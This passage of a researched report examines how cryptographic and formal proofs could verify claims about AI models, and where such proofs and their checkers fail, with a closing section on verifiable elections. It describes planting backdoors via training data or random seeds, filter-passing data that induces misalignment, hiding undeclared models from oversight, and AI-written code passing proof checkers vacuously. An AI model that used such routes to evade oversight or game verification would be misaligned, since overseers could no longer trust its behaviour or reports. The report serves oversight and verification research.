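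A proof of training helps most against backdoors. It would rule out a backdoor that the company adds to the finished model, because the altered weights would not be the result of the declared training. A second kind of backdoor needs an extra precaution, because the company follows the training procedure exactly, on the right data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, that the company prove it drew them properly, or that several independent servers generate them together. The proof would also have to cover every training step, not just a random sample.

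Even this works only when the customer chooses the training method and the data, and the company just provides the computers. The developer of a commercial language model normally chooses both. It could include examples in its dataset that create a backdoor, then give a valid proof that it trained on that dataset.

### Data that passes a filter

A developer might therefore prove that its data passed a safety filter. If it also proved that it trained on nothing else, the public would know that the filter found nothing harmful in any of the training data. But recent experiments give reasons to doubt that this would make the model harmless.

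*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reviews work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 after training models on code with security flaws. Comparable control models did not become misaligned, which suggests that the flawed code was responsible. A filter could look for flawed code, but Woodruff found in 2025 that training on aesthetic preferences can also cause misalignment, and few people would think to filter out opinions about taste. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

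In these cases the filter can work as intended. It checks documents one at a time for known kinds of harm, while the model's behaviour depends on what it learns from all of them together. A proof of training would confirm that no documents bypassed the filter, but not that honest training on approved data produced a well-behaved model. A proof that the developer followed a procedure is only as reassuring as the procedure, and no known procedure guarantees good behaviour.

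### Models and computers that nobody declared

The proofs discussed here show that a developer has something, such as weights that give a certain answer or a record of a training run. A developer has no comparable way to show that it does not have a second model. Suppose a company trains one model with a complete set of proofs and another in secret. Everything it publishes about the first model remains true, and even a full proof of training would not reveal the second, because it covers only the declared run.

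Proofs of individual answers prevent the company from passing off the secret model as the declared one to customers who insist on proofs. The company can still use the secret model for its own research, or sell its answers to people who don't ask for proofs.

Finding undeclared models requires evidence from outside the proofs, such as chip sales records, electricity use, inspections and reports from employees. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare AI with weapons treaties, several of which combine checks on what countries declare with ways to find what they don't. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of declared material, and since 1997 they have also been able to take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites and also allows one member to demand an inspection anywhere in another's territory,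 though no member has done so. Proofs about declared models resemble the accounts and routine inspections, and they could work well for years without anyone looking for undeclared models.

Some undeclared computing would also be hard to detect. Ansari describes methods that spread a training run over many sites with little communication between them, so each site looks like an ordinary data centre. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer leaves no record with any provider. Inspections are therefore more likely to find a secret cluster of 100,000 chips than the same number spread across 1,000 buildings.

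### What regulators can use today

The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations depends on developers' own figures. So did the American reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note is no longer in force. A proof of the computing used could replace the developer's word, but it would not show how capable the model is. Ansari estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and prove that it had stayed well below the limit. Developers can also improve a small model's results by letting it reason for longer or try many answers, and none of the thresholds Ansari reviews counts that computation.

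Ansari therefore assessed ways of overseeing models in use, based on public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon:

| Rating | Meaning | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Records of each customer's usage |
| Near-term | Needs about 2 to 3 years of integration or scaling up | 2 | Inference in an attested enclave |
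| Requires R&D | Needs about 5 to 10 years because key parts are missing | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference |
| Speculative | Exists only as an academic idea | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

None of the four companies offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference or cryptographically attested test results. Some provide evaluation tools, but these produce ordinary reports that readers have to take on trust. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

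The rating for zero-knowledge proofs already looks pessimistic. Ansari's evidence on the companies dates from 22 May 2026, and the assessment refers to demonstrations on small models. FlashProve, which works on a far larger model, appeared six months later and arguably moves the method to "near-term" on Ansari's scale. A provider would still have to build the prototype into its service, so a regulator who demanded proofs for ordinary commercial answers today would probably not get them.

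Ansari also considered who might try to evade each method. He rated 17 of the 20 inadequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself. The other three offer partial protection: attested enclaves, signed records of the tools a model uses, and limits on the number of requests. Zero-knowledge proofs are among the 17 because no company had turned them into a product, not because of a weakness in the mathematics. But a finished product would not change the result much, because a state that controls its own computers can run a model without producing any proofs. The other inadequate methods mostly fail for the same reason, since they need the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

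### Who writes the statement

A valid proof can mislead if its formal statement leaves out something that readers take for granted. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with reward models, which score the answers of other models, in an imagined marketplace that pays workers according to these scores. A provider could prove that its model gave a score of 9 and attach the proof to the wrong worker's answer. In an experiment with two small models, an ordinary proof of inference remained valid after six kinds of substitution in the details of the request, the model or its settings, because the proof's statement did not include those details. When Liao and colleagues added them to the conditions for accepting a score, the check rejected every substitution they tried. They do not claim to prove that the reward model is unbiased or gives sensible scores.

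That omission was technical, and engineers could correct it. Other choices depend on what people want to know, and whoever makes them can decide the outcome. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training reduced a model's error on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its error on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A developer could prove the first result without mentioning the second. It could likewise prove only the face recognition model's overall score of 95.2%.

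A law may refer to all the computation used to train a model, while a developer proves a figure for the final run only. The proof can't determine whether the legal total should include failed attempts, earlier models whose weights the developer reused, or the computation that produced synthetic training data. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer also writes the detailed description of the training run and keeps it secret. Outsiders can check that the run followed the description, but they can't check whether the description matches what the developer told the public. Engineers who verify software mathematically have the same problem when a specification leaves out an important requirement.

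The systems differ in who chooses the test. A developer that publishes its own benchmark proofs makes that choice itself. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor chooses the measure, the pass mark and the texts. ZkAudit lets a user propose any calculation, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a developer may refuse to take part, for instance if the answer would reveal its training data. Somebody must then decide which refusals are reasonable, or the developer will answer only the questions it likes.

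A regulator could publish standard statements before developers know their results, and explain in plain language what each one covers. The public would then depend on the regulator's judgement instead of the developer's, but it could see and criticise that judgement. Criticising it takes much less mathematics than checking a proof. For example, a nurse who knows no cryptography can tell that a high score on multiple-choice medical questions is weak evidence that a model gives patients safe advice.

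## Errors in proof systems and in the programs that check them

A customer who checks a proof sees only that a program accepted it, perhaps as a green tick on a screen. If the proof is supposed to show that a committed model wrote an answer, the tick is reliable only under these conditions:

1. The cryptographic assumptions hold. For example, nobody can find two sets of weights with the same fingerprint.
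2. The protocol is sound, so a prover who breaks the rules has only a negligible chance of success.
3. The equations, which cryptographers call a circuit, describe the model's computation completely.
4. The verifier program carries out every check in the protocol.
5. The compiler translates that program into machine instructions without changing what it does.
6. The device runs those instructions and displays the true result.

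A soundness theorem covers the protocol, provided the assumptions hold. It doesn't rule out mistakes in the circuit, the software or the device.

### Missing equations

The earlier division example shows how a missing equation can let a prover cheat. To divide 1,234 by 16, the prover supplies the quotient 77 and the remainder 2, and the circuit must check that the remainder is below 16. Without that check, the prover could supply the quotient 0 and the remainder 1,234, because 16 × 0 + 1,234 is also 1,234. The prover could therefore replace an intermediate value of the model with zero and still produce a valid proof.

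*SoK* (2024), a survey of 141 known vulnerabilities in SNARK systems, found that missing equations accounted for about 96% of circuit bugs. Ordinary tests rarely reveal them, because an honest prover always supplies correct values, and these pass whether or not the equation is there. Engineers have to look for false values that the circuit would accept, and the survey found that the tools for this have trouble with large circuits.

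A language model's circuit is enormous, but it repeats a few kinds of layer many times, so auditors have fewer distinct equations to read than its size suggests. But one missing equation may affect every layer.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

The Fiat–Shamir transformation is secure only if the program hashes every value the protocol requires. In 2022, Trail of Bits disclosed that implementations of several proof systems performed this step insecurely, which let a malicious user forge proofs. It named this class of flaws Frozen Heart. Developers can fix such a flaw by correcting the program, since the protocol itself is sound.

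*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes a problem that remains even when the program hashes everything correctly. The paper studies a widely used argument based on GKR, a protocol that applies sumcheck to a computation layer by layer. For every hash function a designer might choose, an attacker can construct a circuit for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement. The attacker can also take any circuit and any output, and write a second circuit that computes the same function but lets the attacker "prove" that output, even if it is false.

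Two circuits that always give the same results can differ in security. In some designs for AI proofs, the developer translates its own model into the equations that make up the circuit. An auditor who tested only whether those equations computed the right answers could miss a circuit built to allow forged proofs. It would be safer if an independent group wrote and published the circuit and the developer supplied only the weights.

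The attack requires a specially written circuit, and nobody is known to have used one in a proof of inference, so existing proofs aren't broken. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the circuits highly contrived and expects no practical attacks to follow. But the result weakens the usual argument for security, which treats the hash function as perfectly random. That argument remains valid for an ideal hash function, but the attack shows that for some circuits, no real hash function is good enough.

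Cryptographers already knew that this idealisation would be hard to replace with a firmer assumption. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* shows that, for many well-studied protocols, a standard type of security proof cannot derive the soundness of Fiat–Shamir from any falsifiable assumption, roughly one that an experiment could refute. Confidence in the transformation therefore rests partly on decades of use without a natural example of failure.

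### Faulty setups

A trusted setup can be insecure even if the participants destroy the secret, which is the step people usually worry about. In 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, discovered that the setup for Zcash's first proof system had produced extra values that should have stayed secret. Anyone who had the record of the setup could have used those values to forge proofs and create unlimited coins.

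The company replaced the proof system in October 2018 and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The error came from a research paper that experts had read for years. The participants' honesty offered no protection because they had correctly followed faulty instructions. FlashProve and Sable avoid this risk by using hash-based commitments.

### When a hardness assumption falls

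In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a long list of simple conditions, and the hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. Programmers can express the search for a hash collision as a 3-SAT problem, so the refutation raises the question of whether the commitments are still secure.

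The refutation alone doesn't break them, because it concerns how running time grows as n increases without limit, while a hash function has a fixed size. Suppose the search for a collision in SHA-256 becomes a 3-SAT problem with 50,000 variables. The best general attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> hash computations. To do better, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to take fewer than about 2<sup>n/390</sup> steps at this size. The refutation implies that some algorithm is this fast for large enough n, but 50,000 may not be large enough. Cryptographers would have to study the actual running time to find out.

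The hypothesis never guaranteed the security of elliptic curves either, because the discrete logarithm problem could have been easy even if 3-SAT had been as hard as the hypothesis said. The refutation also did not settle whether P equals NP. A fast enough algorithm for all NP problems would break both kinds of commitment.

The refutation does justify caution about assumptions in general. Computer scientists believed the hypothesis largely because many capable people had failed to find a faster algorithm, and the evidence that hash functions and elliptic curves are secure is of the same kind. AI systems can now help search for attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected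 systems in use. Still, a scheme that has survived serious attacks by both people and AI deserves more trust than a new one that few have examined.

### A verifier with a proof of its own

Engineers can use formal verification to reduce the risk of errors in the protocol and the verifier. In the Lean language, they write the protocol, a theorem such as "the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability", and a proof of the theorem. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that bugs in the many larger tools that help to write a proof are tolerable, because the kernel would still reject an invalid proof.

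The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. Claude helped build FlashProve, and according to Constantin, the team wrote its main security guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

FlashProve includes two verifiers. The slower one is written in Lean and comes with a Lean proof that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The faster one, written in C++, has no such proof, but Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof. This agreement makes an ordinary programming error less likely. It is weaker evidence that the C++ verifier would withstand a deliberate attack, because a forger would look for an unusual proof on which the two differ. A customer could use the C++ verifier for routine checks and run both when the answer matters, such as in a dispute.

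Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the release includes an interactive tool to help. The prover has not been formally verified. An error in the prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal the weights if the program failed to mask them properly, a risk that falls mainly on the developer.

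Formal verification can also find mistakes in a protocol before anyone builds it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an error found this way in 30 pages of mathematics. The company had stated that one of its protocols revealed nothing to an honest verifier, when it could reveal a negligible amount. The error probably made no practical difference, but the people who wrote the mathematics had missed it.

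### What 62 verified instructions covered

Succinct also makes SP1 Hypercube, which proves that an ordinary computer program ran correctly, using a set of equations for each type of machine instruction. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify the equations for 62 instructions against the official description of RISC-V, an open standard for processors.

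Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, reviewed this work for the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM team and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62:

| Type of instruction | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and other control flow | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem; one theorem left out some valid inputs |
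| Reading and writing memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them with the wrong specification; one instruction had no theorem |

Because of a copying error, the theorem assumed that a certain value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean correctly accepted a proof that established nothing about the instruction. Once reviewers fixed the error, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so the equations had been right. In the four cases with the wrong specification, the theorems compared instructions that read two or four bytes with a description of reading one byte.

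The review began with a bug unrelated to Lean. SP1 failed two of a standard set of 64 tests for RISC-V processors. It had never implemented one of the instructions tested, and for the other, a jump, it left out a step that the standard requires. The Lean theorem did not reveal the omission because it assumed that the affected inputs never occurred. The prover crashed on such inputs, and the verifier would have rejected the proof anyway. An attacker could perhaps have used the bug to disrupt a service but not to prove something false. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

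Even the 51 complete theorems cover only one instruction each. They don't show that the steps fit together into a correct run, or that a program reads back from memory what it wrote there. Succinct's announcement listed these gaps as assumptions, along with the correctness of some lookup tables, but the headline claim would still have led readers to expect more than had been proved.

Symbolic Software (2026) reports similar errors in libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library. It found two bugs in the specification of an encryption standard, and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developer, Cryspen, but others can check the specific bugs it reported.

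### Specifications that require too little

A verifier program can satisfy its specification and still be useless if the specification is too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and the proof of its correctness is valid, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

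Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured a related problem: AI-written programs can pass a proof checker without stating any property that the result must have. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs written for HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% stated no such property, and only 1.9% referred to a property defined in the separate specification. On two harder sets of tasks, the share that referred to one was also below 3%.

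Vempaty and colleagues caution that the other 98.1% were not all empty, because a program may state a meaningful property without referring to the separate specification. The checker had also established other properties, such as that the programs would finish running. They blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate rather than the system that wrote the programs.

Their own system rejects any program that doesn't refer to its specification, but 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. Incomplete specifications could explain many of these failures, though errors in translation or in the tests could explain some.

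The figures come from short exercises, so they don't give an error rate for FlashProve, which has explicitly stated security properties. But they are relevant to claims that a verifier is "formally verified". The usefulness of such a claim depends on which theorem the engineers proved and whether it excludes the forgeries that customers care about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that deciding what to prove has become the hardest part of the work, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Their company sells formal verification, but the SP1 review supports their argument, because several of the gaps it found were in the theorem statements and their assumptions.

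### A false theorem in Lean

In September 2026, Trail of Bits got the proof checker Lean to accept an invalid one-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the proof exploited a disagreement between two ways of evaluating the same expression. In one extreme case, a text-handling function returned an empty text according to its logical definition, but its compiled version returned a non-empty text. Lean could use both results, and anyone could prove any statement from the resulting contradiction.

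The Lean team merged a fix for the most urgent part, a memory-safety problem, about three hours after the report. A second fix removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the flaw.

Proofs that used only the kernel were unaffected. The false proof relied on native evaluation, an optional shortcut in which Lean accepts the result of compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and a careful reader of this theorem's list would have noticed an extra entry for native evaluation. Song states that the Lean proofs for FlashProve-Next, the design that also covers hidden instructions, contain no unproved placeholders and don't use native evaluation, so this flaw could not have affected them.

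The kernel can have bugs, however. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) links to an August 2026 post-mortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, of a soundness bug in the kernel. Checking proofs with a second kernel written by other people gives some protection, because a false proof would have to get past both.

Checking a proof with two kernels doesn't reveal that its statement is misleading. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Printing the list of assumptions exposes the tricks in two of the seven files. A third file skips the kernel, and running its proof through the kernel exposes it. Three others use misleading definitions, such as one that gives a familiar symbol a different meaning, and only someone who reads the definitions would notice. These three pass every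 automatic check, including one by a separate kernel written in Rust, because the proofs are valid for the statements as defined.

### The compiler and the device

Compilers are reliable, but they can introduce errors into a correct program. More than 600 issue reports for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, link to Alive2, a tool that checks whether the compiler's optimisations preserve a program's meaning. Tools like Alive2 can contain errors too. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii created pairs of programs that behaved differently to test whether Alive2 would wrongly accept any pair as equivalent.

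Engineers can avoid having to trust the compiler by verifying the machine instructions it produced. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof of this kind for a complete program running on Linux and an ordinary x86 processor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. An obvious next step would be to verify the compiled code of FlashProve's C++ verifier. A proof about machine instructions still assumes that the processor follows its published description.

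Random hardware errors are a minor concern for someone checking a proof. At the higher of the error rates given earlier for training chips, a chip would have about a one in two million chance of an error during a 17-second check. Such an error would be more likely to make a valid proof fail than to make a false one pass. Malicious software is a greater risk. An attacker who controls the customer's phone can make it display a green tick without checking anything. A website that checks proofs on the customer's behalf could do the same. A customer who suspects this can repeat the check on another device with a copy of the program from a different source.

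### Where the checking stops

Each check relies on another program, which may itself need checking. LambdaClass call the kernel the only thing that a user of Lean needs to trust. That is true for checking that a proof follows from its premises, but Gunton lists more things that must be trusted for SP1, including the official RISC-V description, the tools that translated the description and the equations into Lean, the theorem statements and every assumption behind them. In practice, people stop checking when the remaining parts are few and simple enough for specialists to examine directly.

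Using several separately written verifiers reduces the risk, but they can all share an error in the protocol they follow. Suppose each of two verifiers has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets a forged proof through. If the flaws were independent, the chance that both verifiers had one would be 1 in 10,000. But if half the risk came from a shared protocol error, the chance would be about 1 in 200, only half the risk of using one verifier. Reducing the risk further would require a different team to review the protocol and its formal statement as well as write another program.

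Anthropic has published the code for FlashProve's verifiers, so anyone can inspect it, but this helps only if capable people read it. In the SP1 case, the Lean files were public for months before the review appeared. Gunton reports that an AI agent found the contradictory assumptions and wrong specifications after a colleague asked it to list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the standard. Such reviews are now practical to repeat whenever the code changes. An agent can make mistakes, but a person can confirm a reported contradiction much more easily than search thousands of lines for one.

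Companies can also offer rewards for finding flaws, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute. Rewards may matter more for AI proofs than for cryptocurrencies. Thieves who exploit a flaw in a cryptocurrency often reveal it by spending or moving the money, but a forged proof about a model would leave no missing money for anyone to notice. An unclaimed reward is useful evidence that proofs are hard to forge, but it mainly covers people who would rather have the money than the ability to forge them. A developer with billions of dollars at stake, or a government that wanted to hide a training run, might well keep a flaw secret.

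## Verifiable elections as evidence on public trust in proofs

Proofs about AI models are too new for anyone to know how the public will use them. Cryptographers have offered voters proofs of election results for much longer, and researchers have watched people try to check the proofs. Most voters skip the checks or struggle with them, but a few hundred careful checks can expose widespread fraud. The two worst failures described below were mistakes by specialists.

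### How voters can check a count

The University of Tartu teaches that a vote must be cast as the voter intended, recorded as cast, and counted as recorded. Voters check the casting and recording of their own votes, and anyone can check the count. A typical system works like this:

1. Before the election, several trustees jointly create a key. Anyone can encrypt a vote with its public part, but decrypting one takes the trustees' secret parts.
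2. The voter's device encrypts the vote together with a random number, so that two votes for the same candidate look different. It gives the voter a receipt, usually a short fingerprint of the encrypted vote.
3. The election office publishes all the encrypted votes on a public board, where voters can look for their receipts.
4. Several servers in turn shuffle the votes and encrypt them afresh, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server publishes a proof that it did not add, remove or change any votes.
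5. The trustees decrypt the shuffled votes and prove that they did so correctly.
6. Anyone can download the board, run a program that checks the proofs, and add up the votes.

A receipt doesn't show that the device encrypted the right candidate. Some systems therefore let the voter demand the random number used in the encryption and repeat the encryption on another device. The voter then discards that ballot and makes a new one. A dishonest device would have to encrypt the wrong vote before knowing whether the voter will test it.

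The shuffle proof also relies on a challenge that the server can't predict. Suppose a server shuffles list A into list B. To prove that both contain the same votes, it shuffles A again into a list C. The verifier tosses a coin and asks the server to reveal either how it got from A to C or how to get from C to B. If A and B contain different votes, C can match only one of them, so a cheating server fails half the time. Its chance of passing 80 rounds, each with a new C, is 2<sup>−80</sup>. Each answer reveals only half of the path from A to B, so the votes stay anonymous. In a published proof, a hash replaces the coin tosses. Practical systems use shorter proofs for the same purpose.

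### Whether people can do the checks

*From Error to Error*, by Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, analyses the mistakes people made with three verifiable voting systems: Helios, which runs in a web browser, and the paper-based Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II. The mistakes came from a 2014 test in Houston, in which 37 people used each system to vote in 27 mock contests and then tried to verify their votes. They failed to cast a ballot 42% of the time and failed to verify one 53% of the time. Some wrongly believed they had voted. Many ordinary voting methods had a 100% completion rate in the same laboratory.

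The cryptography caused few of these problems. With Helios, the most common error was encrypting a ballot but not logging in to submit it. With the paper systems, it was forgetting to scan the ballot. The most common reason people failed to verify a vote was that they had not cast one. Scantegrity II also required voters to copy 27 codes by hand, and only one person copied them all correctly. Acemyan and colleagues believe that designers can probably prevent such errors. They later tested another verifiable system in *Summative Usability Assessments of STAR-Vote* (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2022), whose full title describes the system as proven to be easy to use. Software could check an AI proof without any action by the customer, so the Houston failure rates are probably too high to apply to AI.

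The experiment did not measure whether people who understand a system trust it more, but Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Intelligo ut Confido*, with 300 people in the UK and a voting system called Selene. After the count, Selene gives each voter a secret tracking number and publishes a list of all the numbers with the votes beside them. Voters can find their own number and read their vote in plain language. A vote buyer could demand to see the number, so Selene lets a voter pick a false one that points to the vote the buyer wanted.

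In the test, a simulated buyer offered 70 pence for a tracking number that showed a particular vote. Zollinger and colleagues counted participants as understanding the system if they voted as they wished and sent the buyer a false number. Only 54 people, or 18%, did this. They gave the system an average trust score of 51.2 out of 80, compared with 45.8 for everyone else. This small difference doesn't show that understanding increased trust, because attentive people may have scored higher on both measures. The test also missed some people who understood the system. Two participants explained the false numbers correctly but did not use one, and many people said they cared about their integrity.

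*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results for a different design, on a different measure. The study tested a registration kiosk with 150 people in a Boston park. The kiosk issues a credential for online voting, and the voter takes part in a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is real. For a real credential, the kiosk first prints a code that commits it to certain values. The voter then picks an envelope containing a random challenge, and the kiosk prints its response. For a fake credential, which a voter can give to someone who is pressuring them, the voter scans the envelope first. The kiosk then has the challenge before it prints the code, so it can print a false proof that looks just like a real one.

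The voter only has to notice whether the kiosk printed its code before being shown the envelope, which requires no knowledge of cryptography. A phone checks the mathematics later. Of the 120 people who learned about fake credentials, 96% understood their use, but 10% mistakenly voted with one. Quizzes and survey questions are easier than outwitting a vote buyer, which may explain much of the difference from Selene.

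Merino and colleagues also asked these 120 people how much they trusted various voting methods, on a scale from −3 to 3. Machines that print a marked paper ballot for the voter to check had the highest average, 1.68. Hand-marked paper scored 1.38, the kiosk system 1.25 and voting entirely online 0.82. But in an earlier study Merino and colleagues cite, only 6.6% of participants noticed that a machine had printed the wrong choices. People can evidently trust a safeguard they would probably fail to use, so a survey showing that the public trusts AI proofs would be weak evidence that the proofs work.

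### How many voters need to check

Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005. *UC Modelling and Security Analysis of the Estonian IVXV Internet Voting System* (2021) recounts that in 2011, when voters had no way to verify their votes, a student demonstrated malware that could alter them. Estonia introduced a way to check votes in 2013. The voter scans a code on the computer screen with a phone, which fetches the encrypted vote from the server and displays the chosen candidate.

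Few Estonian internet voters verify their votes. According to a presentation published by the Council of Europe, voters verified 4,696 votes in 2013, or 3.43% of those cast online, more than the expected 2%. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) reports in *I-voting* that nearly 10% of internet voters checked their votes in the 2024 European election, the highest share up to then.

Even 10% is enough to expose large-scale fraud. The formula for catching substituted answers in a random audit also gives the chance that at least one victim of vote-altering malware checks their vote. Estonians cast 270,818 votes online in the local elections of October 2025, according to Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025), the official results page. For an election of that size, the numbers are:

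| Altered votes | Random checks for a 95% chance of reaching a victim | Share of online voters |
|---|---|---|
| 27,082 (10%) | 29 | 0.01% |
| 2,708 (1%) | About 300 | 0.1% |
| 271 (0.1%) | About 3,000 | 1.1% |
| 27 (0.01%) | About 28,400 | 10.5% |

As with audits of AI answers, a much larger electorate would need hardly any more checks to detect fraud affecting the same share of votes.

These figures assume that victims who check their votes notice the wrong name and report it. If 10% of voters checked but only 6.6% of the victims among them did so, the chance of exposing 271 altered votes would fall from near certainty to 83%. Estonians should do better, because they look for a single name rather than reading a long printed ballot. However, officials might dismiss one complaint as a mistake or a lie, so it may take several complaints to start an investigation. Malware could also target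 people who are unlikely to check. In the Estonian elections of 2013 and 2014, women verified their votes significantly less often than men.

The Estonian check also shows only that the right vote reached the server, not that officials counted it. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) warns that the checks in government internet voting systems, including Estonia's, don't guarantee that officials record and process votes correctly. Merino and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify the Estonian count as a whole. Even so, ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, has found generally high public trust in Estonian internet voting, but also persistent political divisions over it. That trust must rest partly on something other than proof, such as experience with earlier elections.

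### A Swiss proof that accepted altered votes

Switzerland wanted proof that the whole vote count was correct, and Swiss Post and the Spanish company Scytl built a system that was supposed to provide it. In early 2019, Swiss Post opened the system to outside researchers for a public intrusion test. Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society, Olivier Pereira of UCLouvain and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne studied the code and found that the verifier could accept a false result.

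Lewis, Pereira and Teague, in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, traced the problem to the commitments in the shuffle proof. Commitments like the earlier 3G + 5H are binding only if nobody knows a numerical relation between G and H. An authority that secretly chose H = 2G would know that 3G + 5H and 5G + 4H both equal 13G, so it could commit to 3 and 5 and later claim to have committed to 5 and 4. The Swiss system used different mathematics but had the same weakness, because an authority could know such a relation. In a demonstration by Lewis and colleagues, the proof passed even though the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 went into the shuffle and 2, 3, 3 and 7 came out.

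The team found another flaw in the step that replaces the verifier's questions with a hash. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, describes how a dishonest decryption service could turn valid votes into nonsense and still produce a proof of correct decryption that the verifier would accept. An unusual number of unreadable votes might have raised suspicion. A later paper with the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, also describes failures in the check on individual votes.

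Swiss Post did not offer the system for the national vote in May 2019 and abandoned that version in July. It then developed a new system, published the code and offered rewards for finding flaws. Swiss cantons began trials with the new system in 2023.

More checks by voters would not have exposed the Swiss flaws, because the official verifier would have accepted the manipulated proof every time. In Estonia, more checks help because each voter has independent knowledge of one vote. Finding the Swiss flaws took people with the skill to read the program and permission to do so.

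### An election without a result

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) annulled its election. Members had voted through Helios for a month to fill seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the IACR explained that three trustees each held part of the decryption key and that the count required all three parts. One trustee had irretrievably lost their part, so nobody could decrypt the result.

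The cryptography worked as designed. Because decryption required all three parts of the key, no two trustees could secretly read people's votes, but any one of them could accidentally destroy the result. If each trustee has an independent 2% chance of losing a key, the chance of losing the result is about 6% if decryption requires all three keys and 0.1% if it requires two. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the IACR decided to require only two of the three in future. Two dishonest trustees will then be able to break the secrecy of the ballot.

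An AI developer could have a similar accident. If it lost the random numbers that hide its commitments or the records of a training run, it might be unable to prove a true claim. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but repeating a large training run would be expensive.

### The German requirement

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only electronically. The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled on 3 March that their use was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special expertise.

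The court derived this rule from three principles in the constitution. In a democracy, parliament's authority depends on voters having well-founded trust in the result, and officials' duty to run the election properly is not enough to create that trust. In a republic, elections concern all citizens, so monitoring them is a task for citizens too. The rule of law requires that people can see how the state exercises its power. The court also reasoned that large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and has a high risk of being discovered, whereas one faulty or manipulated program can affect every machine that runs it.

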